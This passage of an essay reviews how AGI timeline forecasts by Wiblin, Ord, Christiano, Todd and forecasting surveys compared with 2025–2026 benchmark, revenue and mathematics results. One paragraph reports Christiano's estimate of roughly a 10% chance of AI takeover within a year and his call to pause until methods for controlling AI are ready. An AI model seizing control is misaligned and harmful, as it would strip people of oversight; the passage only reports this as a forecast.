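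Wiblin said this reasoning made 2030, and probably 2035, believable to him as a date for AGI, but he found 2040 hard to believe because the industry might have 10,000 times as much computing power by then. Ord replied that if scaling hadn't worked by 2030 or 2035, that would suggest AI needed a research breakthrough. His reply explains why the wait could be long if AGI hasn't arrived by then, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that AGI won't have arrived.

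Ord expects a further delay before AI changes the economy. He compares a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who would still need experience before running Apple. He guesses that gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

### Three swings of opinion

In early 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many people in the industry that AGI was close. By the end of the year, many of them had moved their forecasts later again. In his January 2026 review, Wiblin attributes the change partly to disappointment that the models' skill at mathematics and code hadn't carried over to other work, and partly to cost. Ord estimated that training models to reason might be a millionth as efficient as training them to predict text. Over about a year, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

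Opinion was already shifting again when Wiblin recorded that review. In December, programmers had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects alone. By April the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier, and the Metaculus median later moved earlier too.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calls the January review possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published. He also shows that AI progress was much steadier than opinion about it. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024 onwards, including the months when people thought progress was stalling.

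### Sorting evidence by surprise

Wiblin's July review asks of each piece of evidence whether he had expected it:

| Evidence | Effect on his date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Very useful agents arrived about a year before he expected | earlier |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annual rate of 700% over six months | earlier |
| Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work | earlier |
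| Claude Mythos put progress three months ahead of schedule | earlier |
| Long reasoning turned out to be cheaper than he had thought | earlier |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | unclear |
| Time horizons kept doubling every four months | none |
| AI was still bad at messy work such as running a shop | later |

The time-horizon row shows why even a dramatic graph may give forecasters little reason to change their minds if they expected it. Suppose a forecaster gives early AGI a 30% chance, and thinks the horizon trend has a 90% chance of continuing if AGI is coming early and a 70% chance if it isn't. Seeing the trend continue should raise the forecaster's estimate only to about 36%, while seeing it stop should lower the estimate to 12.5%.

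The row on reasoning costs corrects his January review, in which he argued that AI would soon cost more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research later found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of a person's. Models were reasoning for longer mainly because the tasks were bigger.

In January, full automation of AI research in 2027 would have shocked Wiblin, while 2028 was imaginable and 2029 or 2030 was plausible. In July he moved each of these dates about a year earlier, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Some of the five pieces of evidence for earlier dates overlap, since revenue grew largely because the agents worked, so together they support a smaller change than their number suggests. Still, the wait until the first plausible year halved, from three years in January to a year and a half in July.

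Later events have weakened two of his judgements. In July he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and in September it solved a Millennium Prize problem. He also thought the jump with Mythos came from an unusually large training run and didn't mark a permanently faster pace, because progress on Anthropic's own index then returned to its old rate for two months. He expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever a company trained a new biggest model. Even a jump worth three months of progress every year would make progress only 1.25 times as fast as usual. METR's main estimate from the same index in November was 1.9 times the usual pace, though with a wide range.

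### Four open questions

Wiblin thinks four unanswered questions explain most of the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years.

To automate research, AI might need the insight of a star researcher, or it might manage with modest judgement, great speed and millions of copies. In one relevant test published by Anthropic, Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong one, and 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. If a quarter of all their choices were mistakes, Mythos would have improved on 31% of all the choices. However, AI models judged which direction was better. A better test would take a random sample of decisions, try both the researcher's idea and the AI's, and compare the results.

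**Are crucial abilities missing?** Wiblin suggests that models may lack original insight and the ability to learn from a few examples in unfamiliar situations. A toddler who has seen one pig, for example, can recognise a drawing of another. Wiblin would take notice if models' written reasoning began to show sudden new ways of seeing a problem, because training doesn't directly reward that. The model that disproved the geometry conjecture instead worked through the possible approaches one by one. Ord would be more impressed by a new branch of mathematics. But people have been wrong about obstacles before. Many thought useful agents would need continual learning, yet such agents arrived without any visible progress on it.

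**How far does training on checkable tasks carry over?** If it carries over well, more practice at mathematics and code might eventually produce a good café manager. Otherwise, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre manager. Wiblin would treat a profitable AI-run shop as strong evidence that AGI was close, but it wouldn't show how well training carries over, because the developer might have trained the model to run shops. A direct test would take two identical models, give one extra training on checkable tasks only, and then set both the same messy work. AI companies may have run this test privately. If carry-over is poor, developers might still be able to overcome the problem by paying people to grade long, open-ended work. Wiblin has seen estimates that this might only double the cost of a training run.

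Wiblin says replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might double the pace of AI progress or multiply it by 10 or 20. A shortage of computing power could limit the speedup, as Erdil argues, and so could the growing difficulty of the problems. One researcher told Wiblin that some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon, but that such gains had only kept progress roughly constant. The most useful evidence would be regular figures from AI companies on their progress, computing power and the share of research done by AI. Outsiders could then see whether progress speeds up as that share rises, after allowing for extra chips.

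### Christiano's one chance in three

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that turned language models into helpful assistants, moved much further than Wiblin in 2026. In March, while working for the US government but writing in a personal capacity, he said there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI wasn't coming soon. He added that forecasters were "flying blind" and that arrival in one to four years fitted existing trends. His statement is compatible with Ord's range, since losing a reason to rule out an early date doesn't by itself give a reason to expect one.

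Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that by November Christiano saw about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if development didn't slow. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and their methods for controlling AI are ready.

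Christiano's one in three is a "could" forecast, because it assumes that nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents superintelligence that year, the overall chance falls to 23%. Ord's July figures imply only about 3% a year before 2029 for a similar milestone. Some of the gap may come from timing, since Ord spoke four months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, but the two clearly disagree as well.

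### Can a wide range be wrong?

A forecast that runs from three years to 100 can still do better or worse than a rival, even though it may seem impossible to refute. Suppose development doesn't slow. Ord gives about a 97% chance that superintelligence won't have arrived by November 2027, and Christiano gives 67%. Its absence by then would favour Ord by 1.4 to 1, while its arrival would favour Christiano by 11 to 1. Each year without superintelligence is therefore weak evidence for the later forecast, while an early arrival would be strong evidence against it.

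Ord's vague milestone is a bigger problem than his wide range of dates. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could take over the world, and people may argue for years about whether science has doubled its pace. Ord accepts that forecasters may struggle to name the year their threshold was crossed.

The other objection is that "we don't know" gives governments an excuse to wait. Ord answers with the example of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the danger just because experts think a quiet year is also credible. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them. Waiting for certainty about AI would leave governments with only crude emergency measures. Ord thinks most governments currently give too little weight to early arrival.

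Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk will make the opposite mistake and drop every project that takes five years to produce results. If a project becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives first, and the chance of that is *p*, it keeps 1 − *p* of its expected value. Ord puts that chance at 20% over five years, so a five-year project needs to be only a little more than 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one to be the better choice. If the chance were 80%, it would need to be more than five times as valuable. He thinks tenfold differences in value between projects are fairly common, though he concedes that work done now has extra value because so few people are doing it. He would like people to specialise, with some preparing for AI next year and others for AI after 2040.

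## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI's arrival yet. But many of the same forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and effects on jobs, and enough of the dates they gave have passed to compare their predictions with what happened.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest invited people to forecast the year's progress in AI. Epoch AI later scored the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents came from the AI Digest's monthly newsletter and from posts on X. About 73% had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. The respondents expected far more from AI than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome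 as bad as human extinction.

The AI Digest asked about five benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine learning (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
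| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks more impressive than it was because two errors partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. Epoch AI's analyst admits to a similar overreaction, having predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December.

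Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the result for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, would have reached only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the shortfall.

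Respondents also forecast poorly on other questions about the wider world. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical risk from its models to "high", and it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were no more accurate. On Epoch AI's scale, on which individuals scored between about −6 and 2, they averaged −0.014 and the others averaged 0.059. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. However, only about a fifth of the others expected HLMI after 2040, so we can't infer much from this result about people who agree with LEAP's date of 2050.

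### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, which Todd joined as a panellist in August 2025.

| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | below Todd's | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
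| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours | 6 hours | about 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | range included the result | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

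The revenue forecasts in the table may cover slightly different sets of companies. The superforecasters' figure and the result cover OpenAI and Anthropic together.

The forecasters' error is clearest for the time horizon. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

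The median expert expected horizons to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which is about 1.2 doublings in the roughly eight months left in the year, or one every seven months. This in effect assumed a return to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, although horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. At the faster pace, 1.5 hours in April becomes 6.4 hours by the end of December, close to Todd's forecast of six.

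Todd had made the same mistake earlier. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He also treated low benchmark scores as if they would rise by equal steps. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 8% a year later, while continued doubling gives 16%. (The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, so this correction helps only with hard new tests.)

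Professionals who follow the time horizon also underestimated progress. Cotra had come third in the AI Digest's survey, ahead of more than 400 other people. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than half of the year's expected growth, counted in doublings. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) still thought the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

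Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He has good evidence for the direction of these errors. His ranking is less certain, because superforecasters forecast a slightly higher time horizon than experts did, and both groups' errors came largely from the same few fast-moving measures.

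Comparing the two surveys suggests that people who expect AGI early have been better at predicting benchmarks than experts in general. The AI Digest's respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than most LEAP panellists expected by the end of 2026, even though the panellists answered about half a year later. Part of the difference may come from which o3 score they had in mind as a starting point, since OpenAI's own test gave about 25% and Epoch AI's gave less than 19%. But that can't explain why most panellists expected less than 32% after another 16 months of progress.

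It is also generous to call the leaders "slightly too optimistic". By Todd's rule of thumb, their six-month predictions take six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long as predicted. That matters little for a prediction about next spring, but if the same factor applied to Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years, the range would become two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody knows whether the factor applies to longer forecasts, since most of those aren't due yet.

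Todd has a stake in the conclusion. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow supports his argument. He also chose which comparisons to show and graded his own informal predictions, judging about three to be on track and three or four too slow. His admission of error is useful, but it also helps his case, because the error was being too cautious. But many of the figures come from LEAP and METR, so readers can check them without trusting his judgement. He also says his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

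### The miss in mathematics

The largest error concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Six were still open in December 2024. The median AI researcher in the survey that Todd cites expected then that AI would need until about 2054 to solve a problem of that kind, but it took 21 months.

The experts LEAP (2025) surveyed in August and September 2025 were closer. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, on a question that also counted cases where AI "substantially" assisted in a solution. A success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but a constant yearly chance that gives 60% over 15 years is only about 6% a year. Most experts probably expected the chance to start lower and grow as AI improved, so they would have given less than 6% for the first year. Todd gave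 7% for an AI solution by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, found a case in which the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as roughly 90 years old. The company published the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

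OpenAI followed this in October with 377 further results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge didn't publish it in prose because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

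People confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, checked that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. A computer can check a proof even if no human has read it. AGI forecasts will never be as easy to settle, because no program can certify that an AI does every job as well as a person.

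The Navier–Stokes proof is the clearer case of AI solving a problem, although people at OpenAI directed the agents. For the Riemann proof, an expert guided Claude through months of repeated work, so a strict judge might count it as assistance, which LEAP's wording also covers.

Todd gives two reasons for his error. He didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. The second reason seemed sensible in 2025. In hindsight, forecasters had strong grounds for expecting AI to progress early in mathematics, because the subject suits reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Many people knew this, but few predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem early.

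Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025. Todd notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". That was dismissal, even if most researchers would have agreed with Marcus at the time. Schmidt deserves credit for a prediction that almost nobody else made, but one success is a poor guide to his judgement in general, because when many people make bold predictions, someone will usually be right.

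The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were also wrong about the order of events, which matters more for AGI than the date. In 2023 they placed the solution of a Millennium-type problem three years after HLMI, but it came while AI was still losing money running a café. Someone who relied on their ordering would have concluded in September 2026 that HLMI had arrived or was about to. People who distinguished checkable tasks from messy ones predicted much better which abilities would come first.

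### Where caution was right

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. This was easier to predict than it sounds. Even if all of the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July had come from American customers, it would have been about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI revenue by half and still be right about GDP.

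Several of the most prominent dated claims about AI have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 such predictions, and by 4 September it had settled five:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | missed |
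| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | came true |

One success in five looks much worse than Todd's "slightly too fast", partly because a prediction in the ledger counts as missed whether it comes true a month late or never. Amodei was not far off for his own company, where Claude was writing 80% of merged code by May 2026, though that figure isn't evidence about code written elsewhere. Hinton was much further off, since the number of American radiologists grew 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Five predictions chosen because they were high-profile also can't show how accurate anyone is in general.

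The list does repeat a pattern from the AI Digest's survey. The prediction that came true was about a competition with clear scoring, and three of the four that failed were about work. An earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, found something similar in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication numbers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue is now the big exception to this pattern, because forecasters underestimate it too.

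Forecasters haven't always expected capabilities to arrive later than they did. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those forecasts with events up to about the release of ChatGPT and judged them "just right" overall. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave several milestones at least an even chance of arriving by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), so most of those forecasts aren't due yet. Anyone who moves every forecast earlier because people underestimated progress over the past 18 months is assuming that the next few years will be equally surprising.

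### From benchmarks to AGI dates

People who expect AGI early and people who expect it late often predict similar benchmark scores, so a good record of predicting those scores may not help identify the best AGI forecasters. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what a high score means.

Benchmarks also leave out much of the work that an AGI would have to do. RE-Bench, for example, has seven well-defined machine-learning problems with quick feedback, while a real AI project may have millions of lines of code and many simultaneous tasks. AI surpassed human experts on RE-Bench in 2025, but companies still employed AI researchers at the end of 2026.

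Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except on revenue, which grew faster than even the survey's AGI-minded respondents had predicted. Patel could still be right despite the revenue growth if AI became very useful to a limited group of customers, such as programmers, without becoming much more useful to everyone else.

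Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The comparison is rough because Naam converts scores on a general index into time horizons, and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

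If the gap stayed fixed at a factor of 33, it would delay a forecast by only about five doublings, which is 20 months if each doubling takes four months, or about three years if each takes seven. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because horizons on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. That conflicts with METR's 2025 finding that AI improved about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. If the gap keeps widening, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still date AGI many years too early.
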